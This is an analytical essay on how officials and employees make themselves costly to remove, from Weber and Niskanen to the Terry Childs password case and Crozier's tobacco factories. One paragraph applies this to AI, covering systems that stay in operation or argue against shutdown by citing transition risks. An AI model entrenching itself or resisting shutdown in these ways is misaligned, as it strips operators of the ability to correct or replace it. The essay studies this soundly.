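# Officials who made themselves irreplaceable, and whether an AI system could do the same

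## What makes an official costly to remove

Entrenchment means keeping a post by making one's removal difficult or damaging. Officials, company managers and ordinary employees have all done it. Some hoarded knowledge or secrets, some tied money or loyal followers to themselves, and some relied on fear of the damage they might do if they left. The best-known American case is J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation and its forerunner for 48 years. Much of the quantitative evidence comes from companies, though, because listed firms publish accounts and newspapers report the dismissal of chief executives.

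The incumbent is the person or system that now holds the post. The principal is whoever has the right to remove the incumbent: a president, a company's board of directors or, for an AI system, its operator. The word "principal" comes from the study of delegation. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Principal Agent Problems* explains that when Congress and the president hand rulemaking and law enforcement to a bureaucracy, they become the principals and the bureaucrats become their agents. The chapter adds that monitoring agents and rewarding or punishing them each achieve little without the other. Dismissal is the heaviest punishment most principals have, so an incumbent who makes dismissal too damaging to the principal escapes a good deal of control.

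### The removal condition

A rational principal removes an incumbent only if it expects to gain more from a successor than it expects to lose by making the change. That expected loss has four parts.

| Part | What the principal stands to lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work lost (W) | Output that stops or suffers until a successor has learned the job | The bookkeeper leaves in the week the tax return is due |
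| Harm (H) | Damage the departing incumbent can do | A dismissed sales director takes the client list to a rival |
| Supporters (S) | Costs that the incumbent's allies impose | A club sacks a popular coach and season-ticket holders cancel |
| Legal and procedural obstacles (L) | Hearings, notice, severance pay, lawsuits | A teacher with tenure has a right to a hearing |

With G for the expected gain, removal pays when

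G > W + H + S + L.

The four-part sum serves only to order the cases in the following sections, and its parts can overlap. For example, the sales director who takes the clients also leaves work undone. Shleifer and Vishny's *Management Entrenchment* (1989) uses a similar condition in economics. It models a board that fires its manager when it expects the firm to earn more than a certain amount, C, of extra profit under someone else. C represents the board's leniency and lack of oversight, so it is near zero for a vigilant board and large for a passive one.

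Suppose that a successor would bring a gain of 10, and that W is 4 while H, S and L are 1 each. The removal cost is 7, so the principal gains 3 by replacing the incumbent and does so. Adding 5 to any one of the parts raises the cost to 12, and the incumbent stays. It makes no difference whether the extra 5 comes from undocumented work, a threat, a crowd of admirers or a clause in a contract. These are expected values, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 also counts as 5.

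The principal's remedy, however, depends on where the 5 came from, and even a large effort aimed at the wrong source can leave the incumbent as safe as before. Training a deputy and writing down the procedures lowers W but does nothing about an incumbent who holds embarrassing letters. To lower H, the principal needs to take away access or make the threat worthless. If the incumbent has supporters, the principal needs to persuade them or find a successor they can accept. To overcome legal obstacles, the principal needs a well-documented case, a settlement, or new rules.

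Good work also protects an official's post, mainly by keeping G small, because an excellent incumbent leaves little for a successor to improve. From here on, entrenchment means raising the principal's cost of removal beyond what good work alone would do. The boundary is blurred in practice, because long and honest service also builds up knowledge that any successor will need months to acquire.

Incumbents often have no part in creating their own legal protection. Managers sometimes do arrange theirs, for example by getting the board to adopt measures that make a hostile takeover harder. But a civil servant's tenure usually comes from a legislature that wanted to stop politicians from giving posts to their friends. *Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway, 2026) models both officials whom an administration can dismiss at will and officials whom it can dismiss only for cause. Alexander and Holloway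 wrote during an effort to strip United States federal employees of tenure protection, and they compare that effort to the conditions that led to those protections some 150 years ago. Much of what an official learns, such as the agency's records system or the fine points of procedure, has little value in any other job. People have more reason to learn it if they expect to stay, which is another argument for tenure. So the public may have chosen a high L for its benefits.

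### Useful, indispensable, entrenched, powerful

People use these words loosely of the same colleague, but each describes something different.

A temp who types fast is useful. The office misses her on Monday and has somebody else by Tuesday.

An incumbent is indispensable when work the principal needs would stop or badly suffer without them, which amounts to a very large W. For example, the only mechanic on an island who can keep the old ferry running is indispensable, but may never have wanted to be and may have been asking for an apprentice for years.

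A tennis club treasurer who has made himself the sole signatory on the club's bank account is entrenched. Any member could do the sums, but replacing him would take weeks of letters to the bank. Shleifer and Vishny give a similar example of a secretary whose files nobody else can follow.

A head waiter who assigns the Saturday shifts has power over the staff, who do him favours and laugh at his jokes. But the owner would lose almost nothing by dismissing him tomorrow.

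Any of these conditions can lead to another. The mechanic could start naming his terms, and the head waiter could build a following that would leave with him. But evidence for one condition is not evidence for the others. Many writers on irreplaceable people miss this, usually by showing that somebody had influence and concluding that nobody could have removed him.

### What the principal believes

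A principal decides whether to remove an official by estimating how much harm the removal would do. If a president believes that an official holds ruinous secrets, the official is just as safe whether or not those secrets exist. Shleifer and Vishny's model likewise requires only that the board "perceives" a rise in the manager's value relative to the alternatives. The board need not know whether the investment that produced the rise was a good one.

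Only about 2% of chief executives of large American companies are fired each year. That rate alone doesn't show that boards find firing costly, since most chief executives might deserve to stay. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the finance professor Lucian Taylor therefore modeled a board that cannot observe a chief executive's ability directly, learns about it over time, and keeps deciding whether to replace him. Taylor took departures between 1970 and 2006, used press reports to separate firings from retirements, and estimated how costly a firing must seem to a board for firings to be that rare. Knowledge at Wharton reports his estimate as about $1.3 billion on average, of which about $300 million was the company's real cost in severance, search fees and upheaval. Without the other $1 billion, the model predicts that boards would fire 13% of chief executives a year.

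Taylor calls that billion entrenchment. It covers costs to directors that shareholders don't bear, such as the stress of a change at the top or the loss of a business ally or golfing friend. This use of the word is narrower than the one above, and it doesn't imply a miscalculation, since directors may have known the company's cost and added their own to it. Most of this entrenchment falls under S in the four-part scheme, though unusually the supporter is a board member with a vote.

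The estimate deserves some caution. Taylor infers the cost from how seldom boards act, so his figure also includes anything else that slows them down and that his model leaves out. The estimate is also an average across firms that differ widely, and in the larger half of the S&P 500 the entrenchment cost was close to zero. Taylor notes that shareholders may knowingly accept some of the cost, for example by appointing a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive.

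Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, reached a similar conclusion using newer data on listed North American firms from the mid-1990s to 2019, whose boards fired about 3% of chief executives a year. His model too treats entrenchment as a non-monetary cost to the board, made up of personal ties and the embarrassment of having hired the wrong person. Without it, he estimates, average chief-executive pay would be 9.1% lower, because a board that can hardly threaten dismissal has to buy effort with performance pay instead. The effective cost of replacing a chief executive is only about 15% higher for boards with little independence than for those with a lot.

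Principals can also be mistaken, as the San Francisco criminal case *P. v. Childs* (California Court of Appeal, 2013) shows. Terry Childs was the principal engineer of the city's new fibre-optic network. At first all the network engineers could see its settings, and both Childs and his assistant had the password needed to administer it. From the spring of 2007 only Childs had the password. His supervisor, Herbert Tong, found out that May but chose not to confront him. Tong feared that Childs would retaliate by working less, and he believed that a password-recovery feature would let a new administrator in if necessary.

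Tong was wrong about the feature. By the end of 2007 Childs had disabled it on the devices in city departments, at first with Tong's agreement. He could not disable it on the core devices, so he erased their saved copy of the settings, which meant that any attempt to use the feature would wipe the settings completely. When the city reassigned him on 9 July 2008, he gave false passwords and then none. The city could not administer its network until 21 July, when he gave the correct passwords to the mayor. Nothing broke down in those twelve days, but the city could not add departments or change settings, and it had to postpone maintenance on the building's power supply. It paid consultants $646,000 and spent staff time worth another $220,000. Tong had worried about a small part of what made Childs hard to remove and overlooked most of it, and removing him had become harder while Tong waited.

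### Why intent is hard to prove

An expert who is too busy to write down what they know looks very much like one who hides it. Both leave no documentation, get called on holiday, and say that explaining the job would take longer than doing it. The principal may even have caused the missing documentation by giving the expert too much work. Tong was under pressure to finish the network, and Childs was the one finishing it.

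The same difficulty arises with senior managers. Shleifer and Vishny concede that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the firm, even though they also entrench the manager. A chief executive who knows railways and invests the firm's money in them may be serving the shareholders, himself, or both. They also admit that it would be extremely hard to rule out the simpler explanation that managers spend money on projects they enjoy.

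Catherine Connelly and three colleagues define knowledge hiding as deliberately concealing information that another person has requested. According to a Smith School of Business *Research Brief*, their first study surveyed 36 employees of a Canadian financial firm every day for several days. Just over 10% of the episodes in which knowledge might have been shared involved hiding. When people fail to share, according to the brief, it is usually because they don't have the knowledge. The rate may differ outside this small sample from one firm, and people who hide things may not report it in surveys. Still, the study is a reason not to assume from the start that someone who fails to share knowledge is hiding it.

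Knowledge hiding means withholding knowledge that someone has requested. RealKM's *Knowledge withholding, hiding & hoarding* (2023) separates it from hoarding, in which people protect knowledge that nobody has asked for, and from disengagement, in which they neither share nor actively withhold. A principal who has never asked for an official's notes can hardly tell these apart. Asking takes little effort and often helps, since an expert who is only overworked will usually hand over something, however untidy. A refusal is more informative but not conclusive, because Connelly and her colleagues also found rationalised hiding, in which the person gives a reason for withholding, and that reason may be a genuine legal or ethical duty.

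San Francisco repeatedly asked Childs for the passwords, and his motive for refusing was disputed throughout a six-month trial. Prosecutors argued that he wanted job security. He had told a colleague during talk of layoffs that he had "the keys to the kingdom", and he could not pass the criminal background check that part of the work now required. Childs said the remark was a joke about his skill, and that he was protecting the network from managers who were lax about security. Some expert witnesses supported him, calling it unwise to give out passwords over a speakerphone, as the city had wanted him to do, and a defence expert said managers should not normally have such access. But other evidence badly weakened his defence. He had applied to copyright the network's design, and his application placed details of it in a public library. He had also not mentioned security on the day he refused.

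The jury convicted Childs and he received four years in prison, but the verdict does not settle why he did it. The offence was knowingly and without permission denying computer services to an authorised user, whatever the reason. Principals can also act without establishing a motive. The city didn't need to understand Childs's character to see in 2007 that one man held all the passwords, and within days of regaining control it made the network a team project. A claim that somebody entrenched himself on purpose also needs evidence of a refused request, a false statement, or a precaution that makes sense only if he expected to be removed.

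People now ask about entrenchment by AI systems for two reasons. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains, and an organisation may have every legal right to switch a system off but no workable alternative to it, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). A system's intent can also be hard to judge. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a rubric for catching models that argue against a shutdown by citing transition risks or the loss of institutional memory, but an honest adviser might raise the same objections.

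## Weber on indispensable bureaucracies and official secrets

Terry Childs made himself hard to remove by keeping the passwords to one city's network. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) asked more broadly why whole administrations are so hard to do without, and whether this gives officials power over the people they serve. His answer depends on distinguishing the apparatus, meaning all the officials, files and routines together, from the individual officials. For example, a country may be unable to manage without its tax administration but still able to replace any tax official within a month.

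Weber made the argument in *Economy and Society*, which his widow published in 1921/22. The bureaucracy he describes there is an ideal type, a simplified model that real offices match only in part. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise it as a hierarchical, rule-bound and impersonal body of professional officials, chosen on merit. Beetham (1974), in *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics*, adds that *Economy and Society* treats bureaucracy largely in isolation from politics, and that Weber dealt with its limits in his political writings. Those writings matter here too, because Weber says most about secrecy where he was arguing with actual officials.

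### Why an apparatus is hard to replace

Weber's chapter *Bureaucracy* (1968 translation) ranks a fully established bureaucracy among the social structures that are "the hardest to destroy". The argument has five premises:

1. Modern administration consists of specialised tasks, and each task takes training and long practice.
2. Officials carry out these tasks under general rules and from written files, so that one person's work fits with everyone else's.
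3. Officials obey instructions by habit, and the public is used to following the same rules.
4. People outside the apparatus lack the training and the habits, so they cannot improvise a replacement when the work stops.
5. More and more of daily life, in private business as well as in government, depends on the work continuing.

Weber concluded that interrupting a bureaucracy's work causes chaos, and that the people it governs can neither do without it nor replace it. Its officials also share an interest in keeping it going, because they depend on it for their living.

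Weber thought the habit of obedience mattered more than the files. Followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to abolish property rights and domination by destroying public documents. Weber called this naive, because people would keep following the accustomed rules without the papers. When commanders reassemble a scattered army, or a government reopens its offices after a revolt, they appeal to existing habits. So a principal who wanted to build a second administration from scratch could copy every file and still lack most of what made the old one work.

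Weber's conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise, which holds better for some offices than for others. A newcomer might learn to issue fishing licences in a week, while running a railway timetable takes years of practice. The conclusion applies best to large administrations whose work is difficult and cannot wait.

### Why one official is easy to replace

The features that protect a bureaucracy do little to protect its individual officials. A successor can learn the rules and read the files. In Weber's pure type, officials own neither their posts nor the money and equipment they use, and they keep official business separate from their private households. They are loyal to the purpose of the office, not to a particular master. When a post falls vacant, the authorities appoint someone else.

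Earlier officials often had a stronger personal hold on their posts. In France, England and the Papal State, some bought their offices. Others collected taxes for a ruler, handed over an agreed sum and kept the surplus. These men had something like a property right in the post, which a ruler had to buy out, override or respect. Modern salaried officials lost that protection, although they have tried to regain some of it through civil-service laws.

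Because modern officials serve the office, the apparatus will work for anyone who gains control of it. Weber gives the example of a country under enemy occupation. The occupier needs to replace only the top officials, and can do so with little disruption, even though they look the most important from outside. The rest keep working because everyone, above all the enemy, has a vital interest in their doing so. If the occupier dismissed the entire staff, it could not run the country.

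His other example is Otto von Bismarck, who dominated Prussian and then German government from 1862 to 1890. Bismarck had removed every independent statesman from among his ministers and made the rest wholly dependent on him. This left no rival in the cabinet and no obvious successor, but it did not make him irreplaceable. When he resigned, he was surprised that the ministers went on running their departments unperturbed, now taking direction from someone else because he had trained them to take it from the top.

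The example concerns the running of departments and does not show how well anyone directed policy afterwards. Weber later judged that Bismarck had left Germany with parties unfit to govern and officials who failed whenever they had to decide political questions. If that is right, the loss was large but took years to appear. William II, the young emperor who forced Bismarck out, could hardly have foreseen it, so the prospect of it did not protect Bismarck.

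Ambitious juniors further weaken the individual official's position. According to Weber, a monarch has a far stronger hold over bureaucratic officials than feudal rulers had over their vassals, because there are always candidates waiting for promotion. Officials with no private income also have much to lose by being difficult, so rulers gain power when they recruit from families without property.

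Weber allowed two exceptions. Officials with their own money can risk dismissal. Officials from a class whose support the monarch believes he needs can also block his will permanently. Weber mentions the "canal rebels" of Prussia, conservative officials who opposed a canal that the king wanted built. In the terms of the removal condition, they were protected by S, the supporters' part of the cost, rather than by their administrative skill, since the king could have found other people to do the work.

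Childs had no such backing. He was protected because he kept to himself passwords that Weber's rules would have placed in the city's files. When an official seems irreplaceable, it helps to ask whether the knowledge or the loyalty would stay behind if that person left.

### Indispensability does not bring power by itself

Weber argued that officials do not necessarily rule a country just because their administration is so hard to replace. Slaves were indispensable wherever an economy rested on their labour and free men avoided work as degrading, yet they did not hold power in those societies. He made the same point against socialists who argued that industrial workers would become powerful because the economy could not do without them.

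The example refutes the general rule that being indispensable gives people power. Being needed can still help, though, and some workers who do what nobody else can do have gained a good deal of power. Weber doesn't explain why slaves didn't. A likely reason is that owners needed slaves as a group but could sell, punish or kill any one of them, and used force to stop them from withholding their work together. An official who threatens to resign alone faces a milder version of the same problem, because the state needs officials but may not need that particular one.

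Weber considered a bureaucracy a very effective instrument for whoever controls it, but he thought this did not determine how much weight its officials' own opinions carry. A well-drilled army, for example, can make a king powerful even if its sergeants have no say in when he goes to war. Weber thought historians had to judge the officials' influence case by case.

### The dilettante and the expert

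Weber nevertheless believed that officials' knowledge usually gives them great power. He wrote that any political master faces the trained official as a "dilettante facing the expert". He applied this to voters who can recall their officials, parliaments that can bring down ministers, elected presidents and hereditary monarchs. They may all have the right to dismiss, but that right doesn't give them the knowledge they need to judge what officials tell them.

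For example, a minister wants building permits issued in two weeks instead of eight. The officials answer that the law requires three consultations and that a two-week limit would lead to many appeals. They may be right, though they may also dislike the extra work. Unless the minister knows the law and the caseload, he has to trust them, seek advice elsewhere, or give an order whose consequences he can't foresee. Dismissing the head of the permit office wouldn't help much, because the next head would also know more than the minister and might well give the same answer.

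This explains how Weber could say both that a monarch replaces officials easily and that he is powerless against them. The officials have power over what becomes of his policies, even though he controls each official's career.

Weber argued that an absolute monarch is in one way worse off than a constitutional king, because he gets all his information from his own officials. A constitutional king also hears public criticism of them and can use it. Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. His officials dismissed them as a dilettante's passing ideas and did not carry them out.

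That example is weaker evidence than Weber took it to be. Officials can ignore an order without superior knowledge if they are confident that the king will not find out or will not insist. Those officials may also have sided with the landowners who profited from serfdom. Weber gives the episode one sentence and does not try to separate these explanations.

The expert's advantage also depends on whom the expert is dealing with. Weber thought that private businesses know more about their own trades than the officials who regulate them. An official loses nothing when official statistics are wrong, but a miscalculation can ruin a firm. Secrets are also safer in firms' books than in government files. Rulers have tried to use experts against one another by setting up councils. Several specialists submitted written opinions and argued, and the ruler then decided. Weber reports that such councils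 were common under early absolute monarchs, but says that no general verdict on their success is possible.

### Official secrets

Officials can also widen the gap deliberately by hiding what they know and intend. Harper's Magazine's *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009) reprinted the best-known passage on this, in which Weber calls the official secret "the specific invention of bureaucracy". Such a secret is knowledge that officials gain in office and withhold from the public and from those who supervise them.

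In *Economy and Society*, Weber accepts that diplomats and soldiers have to conceal some things from foreign powers, and that firms have to conceal some things from competitors. But he complains that officials keep secrets far beyond these fields, where their work gives them no reason to.

Weber's wartime essay *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* (1918), often translated as "Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany", traces the power of officials to two kinds of knowledge. Technical knowledge comes from specialist training, such as a degree in law or engineering. Official information (*Dienstwissen*) consists of the concrete facts of a case, which only officials can get, through the administrative apparatus. The essay appears in English in Weber's *Political Writings*.

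The difference is easy to see with a bridge. Any competent engineer, in or out of government, can say how much rust a steel girder will bear, but only the roads department knows how much its inspectors found last spring. An engineer hired by parliament can't say whether the bridge is safe without those inspection reports.

Technical knowledge and knowledge of the facts have to be checked in different ways. Weber wanted a parliamentary committee to test officials' technical claims by cross-examining experts under oath, with the responsible officials present. Outsiders might need to read the files, inspect the site or question witnesses to get the facts. The Reichstag, Germany's national parliament, had no right to do any of this, so Weber wrote that it was condemned to both amateurism and ignorance.

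Officials make ordinary facts secret simply by classifying them as official business. Weber called this their most important instrument of power and said that its real purpose was to shield the administration from control. Junior officials still have superiors who can ask for the file, but department heads, who handle political questions, have nobody above them who both understands the work and can insist on seeing the papers.

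In *Economy and Society*, Weber says officials resist parliamentary inquiry out of a "sure power instinct" and prefer an ill-informed parliament because it is powerless. But he adds that they want it ignorant only as far as this suits them. A department that needs money for new ships, for instance, will want members to know how old the present ships are. The 1918 essay also cites concern for prestige, vanity and the wish to work unchecked. Senior officials also wanted to keep ministerial posts for their own promotion, and a parliament that learned how departments worked might produce rival candidates.

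The essay lists the matters that should stay confidential as the technical secrets of competing industries, military technology, and ongoing foreign negotiations. Weber was indignant that hundreds of people had learned of confidential discussions about submarine warfare, and that distorted versions had reached the press. He wanted some members of parliament to know even these secrets, through a small committee bound to confidentiality. A justified secret, for Weber, is one that officials keep from enemies and competitors, and usually from the public, but share with a few of their supervisors.

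Weber wrote the 1918 essay as part of a campaign to give the Reichstag a right of inquiry, so he was not a neutral observer. *Zur Politik im Weltkrieg* (1984), the critical edition of his wartime writings, includes bills he drafted for that purpose in 1917. He offers no evidence that officials kept secrets out of vanity rather than an honest fear of leaks, and the submarine affair had given them good reason for that fear. His case about the effect of secrecy is stronger, because a parliament without the facts could not control the administration, whatever its officials' motives.

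Weber also did not expect inquiry to make politicians as knowledgeable as officials. A permanent under-secretary with specialist training will always know the department's business better than the minister, in England as much as in Germany, and Weber thought this was right. In his view, officials should know the means, but politicians should choose the goals, and they needed the facts to do so.

An official secret normally protects the bureaucracy more than any one official. When the head of a department leaves, the successor inherits the files and the secrets in them, and parliament remains as ignorant as before. A secret helps an official stay in office only if it would leave with him or if he could use it against those who might dismiss him. J. Edgar Hoover's files on politicians, for example, were useful to him because he controlled them personally.

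### How secrecy impresses people

In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, Weber's contemporary Georg Simmel (1906) treats secrecy as a general form of social life that is neither good nor bad in itself. People hide crimes, but they also hide generous acts to avoid seeming to want praise. Simmel asks what people gain from having a secret at all, while Weber asks what officials gain by hiding particular facts.

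He answers that a secret gives its holder an exceptional position, largely regardless of what the secret is. People value a possession more when others have to go without it. This leads to the typical mistake of assuming that whatever is secret must be important. Children boast, "I know something that you don't know", and the boast can work even when there is nothing to know. The English Parliament long kept its sittings secret, and as late as the reign of George III newspapers risked criminal penalties for reporting them.

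The less a principal knows about an official's locked cabinet, the more it may seem to contain, so even an empty one can protect the official from dismissal. Opening it could leave the principal with almost nothing to lose by dismissing the official, but a principal who fears the contents may prefer to leave it shut.

Simmel also explains why secrets are hard to keep. A secret confers power because its holder could use it to surprise or ruin somebody, and the holder is always tempted to reveal it. The holder feels most powerful when telling the secret, but it is then no longer a secret. An official who relies on one damaging fact can therefore carry out the threat only once. Simmel argues from observation and presents no measurements, so his essay explains how a secret might raise an official's standing but not how often this happens.

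### A bureau that alone knows its costs

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the American economist William Niskanen turned a similar idea into a model. A bureau supplies a service to a sponsor, usually a legislature, that pays for it. The bureau knows how much the sponsor values the service, but the sponsor doesn't know what the service costs to supply. The bureau wants the largest budget it can get, so it offers a fixed amount of service for a fixed sum, which the sponsor can only accept or reject.

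Suppose Q units of the service are worth 100Q − Q² to the sponsor and cost 60Q to produce. Each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before but still costs 60. The 20th unit is worth 61 and the 21st is worth 59, so a sponsor who knew the cost would stop at 20.

The bureau prefers to produce more. It can ask for any budget up to the full value of the service, as long as the money covers its costs. It reaches that limit at 40 units, where the value, 100Q − Q², equals the cost, 60Q.

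| Who decides | Output | Value to sponsor | Budget | Sponsor's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor that knows the cost | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Bureau that alone knows the cost | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

The bureau produces twice the output with twice the budget. It wastes nothing in the usual sense, since it spends the whole 2,400 on the service. But the 40th unit costs 60 and is worth only 21 to the sponsor.

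The bureau gets this result because it alone knows its costs, which is the advantage Weber described, and because it can make a single all-or-nothing offer. The sponsor would be no better off knowing the costs if it still had to accept 40 units or none. It could do much better by choosing the quantity itself, even without seeing the accounts.

Gary Miller and Terry Moe included this in their 1983 criticism of Niskanen. They argued that legislatures are not as passive as the sponsor in his model. A legislature can monitor the bureau and bargain with it, for example by making the bureau state its terms before the legislature reveals how much it wants. In a simple version, the bureau must quote a price per unit, and the sponsor then decides how many units to buy. At a price of 60, the sponsor buys 20 units and the budget is 1,200. If the bureau exaggerates and quotes 70, the sponsor buys 15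 and the budget falls to 1,050. The bureau can't cover its costs below 60, so if it wants a large budget, it does best to quote the true figure.

Bargaining does not always reveal a bureau's true costs. Suppose the true cost is 30 per unit. If the bureau quoted that honestly, it would sell 35 units and bring in 1,050. By quoting 50, it sells only 25 units but brings in 1,250, and it needs only 750 of that to do the work. Hiding its costs still helps the bureau, but the sponsor now gets too little of the service at too high a price, whereas Niskanen predicted that the sponsor would get too much.

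Empirical studies have given the model mixed support. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, found better evidence that agencies ask for larger budgets than that officials profit personally from them. Niskanen himself came to think that bureaus care less about their total budget than about what is left after necessary costs.

The evidence for the all-or-nothing offer is firmer. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied school-budget votes in Oregon, where local boards proposed a budget and the law set what the district could spend if voters refused. Boards tended to obtain more when that fallback was too low to keep the schools running. The voters' bad alternative gave the boards leverage even without hidden knowledge of costs. This is closer to indispensability than to secrecy, and it shows that providers of a needed service can get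 more money when they also control the offer.

In Niskanen's model, however, a larger budget can make an official's post less safe. If the sponsor receives 20 units for 1,200, closing the bureau would lose it a net gain of 400. If it pays 2,400 for 40 units, it would lose nothing by closing the bureau, and any rival supplier with a slightly better offer could take the bureau's place. An official who wants above all to stay therefore has a reason to leave the sponsor some net gain.

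## Power from doing what nobody else can do

Weber used slaves to show that being needed does not by itself give people power, but he did not say what else it takes. The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, offered a definition that helps to fill the gap. He took A's power over B to be the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

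power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Ease includes the time, effort and money needed to go elsewhere. A village with one plumber depends on him less if another works ten minutes away than if the next one is a day's drive away. Emerson gave only the direction of these effects and left their size to be measured case by case.

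This kind of power exists between two parties, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom. A caretaker who alone understands a school's boiler may have power over the head teacher but none over his own landlord. A person can also have power without using it, and it becomes visible only when they ask for something the other party would rather not do. The island mechanic who keeps the old ferry running and asks only for an apprentice may have a great deal of power that he has never used.

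### Dependence runs both ways

A also depends on B, so each has some power over the other, and Emerson called the difference a power advantage. The ferry company can't sail without its mechanic, but he can't easily leave the company if he owns a house on the island and there is no other engine to repair. Weber's slaves are an extreme case, since they depended on their owner for food and for their lives.

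Emerson thought that lopsided relations tend to change, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker one looks for a way out. There are four ways to restore the balance. Take a firm with an accountant whom it can't replace:

1. The firm can want her work less, for example by dropping a report that only she can produce.
2. It can find another source by training a second accountant.
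3. It can make her want the job more, usually with money or prestige.
4. It can join forces with the other firms that might hire her, which leaves her fewer alternatives. Competition law often forbids this.

Workers use the fourth method when they form a union, since an employer who could replace any one of them can't so easily replace them all.

Emerson illustrated the third method with made-up numbers for a group of five. The group's dependence on its most valued member is 5, but his dependence on the group is only 1, because other groups would gladly have him, so he is the most likely to leave. If the group gives him enough status to raise his dependence to 5, the relation is balanced again, and the group gives up little by doing so. But a grand title and public honours may also win an official admirers, whose anger would make it harder for a principal to remove him later.

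Emerson also asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher more than its centre fielder because pitching matters more, or because good pitchers are harder to find. He believed scarcity was the deciding factor, though he argued from the example and gave no measurements. If he was right, an official can gain power from fairly humble work as long as few others can do it.

### Machine breakdowns in the tobacco factories

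In *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of a 1963 French book, the sociologist Michel Crozier studied factories where repairing machines was humble work. He calls the employer only "the Monopoly", but *Michel Crozier's Long March* names Seita, the French state tobacco monopoly, among the organisations he investigated.

Rules covered almost everything in these factories. Head office fixed the production targets, and seniority decided who got which job. Even a factory's director could not hire or dismiss workers. A workshop had 60 to 130 production workers, mostly women, and a supervisor who mainly kept accounts, ordered supplies and moved people between jobs. It also had about a dozen maintenance workers, each typically in sole charge of three machines. The maintenance workers answered to the factory's technical engineer, so the supervisor could not give them orders.

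The rules made every important event predictable except machine breakdowns. They specified in detail what should happen to jobs and pay after a stoppage, but they could not determine when a machine would stop or how long the repair would take. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and nobody else in the workshop knew enough to check their work.

If a repair took more than an hour and a half, the production workers had to work harder afterwards to make up the lost output. After a longer stoppage, they might have to do unpopular odd jobs for less pay or lose their places to more senior colleagues. Officially, neither group had authority over the other, but one production worker told Crozier's team that the maintenance workers were "the ones who give the orders" and that the production workers depended on them.

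Crozier asked 92 production workers whether the maintenance workers tried to repair a stopped machine as fast as they could. A third said yes, 55% said it depended on the man, and 12% said no. In two factories he could also compare the machine operators, who dealt directly with the maintenance workers, with the women who collected the finished product and the men who fed the machines.

| Do they try to repair machines quickly? | Yes | It depends | No |
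|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Collectors and feeders | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The operators dealt with the maintenance workers most but complained about them least. Crozier took this as a sign of dependence, since an operator who has to ask the same man for help tomorrow would be unwise to resent him openly. But the operators may have known better how hard the men worked. The operators were also more critical than the others of the technical service as a whole, which favours Crozier's reading because that complaint named nobody. Still, the comparison rests on only 58 people.

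The supervisors suffered from the arrangement too. They could become experts in supplies and paperwork, but that didn't help them solve the problem that worried the workers most. Fewer than half of the supervisors said they would choose to join the Monopoly again, compared with about three-quarters of the production and maintenance workers.

The maintenance workers made sure nobody else learned to repair the machines. According to the English edition of Crozier's *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), they considered it unforgivable for an operator to tinker with her own machine, and they never explained a repair. They ignored the blueprints and maintenance instructions, and made them disappear from the factories. Each man adjusted his machines by rule of thumb, so only he knew the right settings. The missing blueprints are stronger evidence of intent than unwritten notes would be, because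 somebody must have removed the blueprints, while notes can go unwritten for lack of time.

Crozier concluded from his research that people gain power over others by controlling an uncertainty that matters to those others, and so they try to keep the basis of that control secret. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the same book, he objects to earlier researchers who explained such behaviour mainly by workers' feelings about being ordered around. He saw the members of an organisation as people pursuing their own strategies. Secrecy made sense for the maintenance workers because a repair manual that anyone could follow would have given the production workers an alternative to relying on them.

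The technology only partly explains the men's power. Variable raw material made the machines stop unusually often, but other factories in France and abroad handled comparable problems much better, and nobody there regarded breakdowns as crucial. At the Monopoly, strict rules had removed nearly every other uncertainty, and with it nearly every other source of influence. Supervisors, for example, could not hand out promotions, which might have given them something to bargain with.

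The maintenance workers' power was also less secure than it looked. Nobody had formally granted it, and the men feared that reorganisation would end it. Crozier thought their constant hostility to supervisors and managers helped them stay united. They also led the local union branches. The production workers put up with them partly because both groups wanted to defend the job security and seniority rights that most French industrial workers lacked. Some maintenance workers occasionally tried to form their own union, and the threat of a split alarmed the production workers.

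All this is good evidence that scarce skill can bring influence, but weaker evidence that it protects a job. State employment already protected the maintenance workers' jobs, and seniority would probably have protected a bad repairman almost as well as a good one. Crozier also did not study what happened when managers tried to remove one of them.

### Work that superiors would rather avoid

Low-ranking staff can also gain power from tasks that their superiors could do but don't want to, as the sociologist David Mechanic argued in *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962). He traced their power to control over access to information, people and "instrumentalities", meaning equipment, money and other resources. For example, a secretary who decides which letters reach the director's desk controls what the director learns by post.

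Mechanic's main example was a state mental hospital that the sociologist Thomas Scheff had studied. The ward doctors had heavy administrative duties, stayed only a short time, and often took little interest in running the ward. The attendants took over some of the doctors' work and in return gained a say in decisions about patients. If a doctor did not keep to this bargain, the attendants might stop passing on information and let patients pester him with requests they normally handled.

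The doctors had what Emerson calls an alternative, since any of them could have learned the ward's routine, but they preferred to spend the time elsewhere. Similarly, professors in a university department could easily draw up the timetable themselves, but they would rather leave it to a secretary, so they are polite to her in the week she assigns the early classes.

This kind of power lasts only while the superior keeps avoiding the work. A new head of department who enjoys making timetables can end it quickly, while a new supervisor at the tobacco factory would have needed years to learn the machines. Mechanic proposed hypotheses and illustrated them with other people's research, so his article explains how such bargains work but doesn't show how common they are.

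### Testing the idea in breweries

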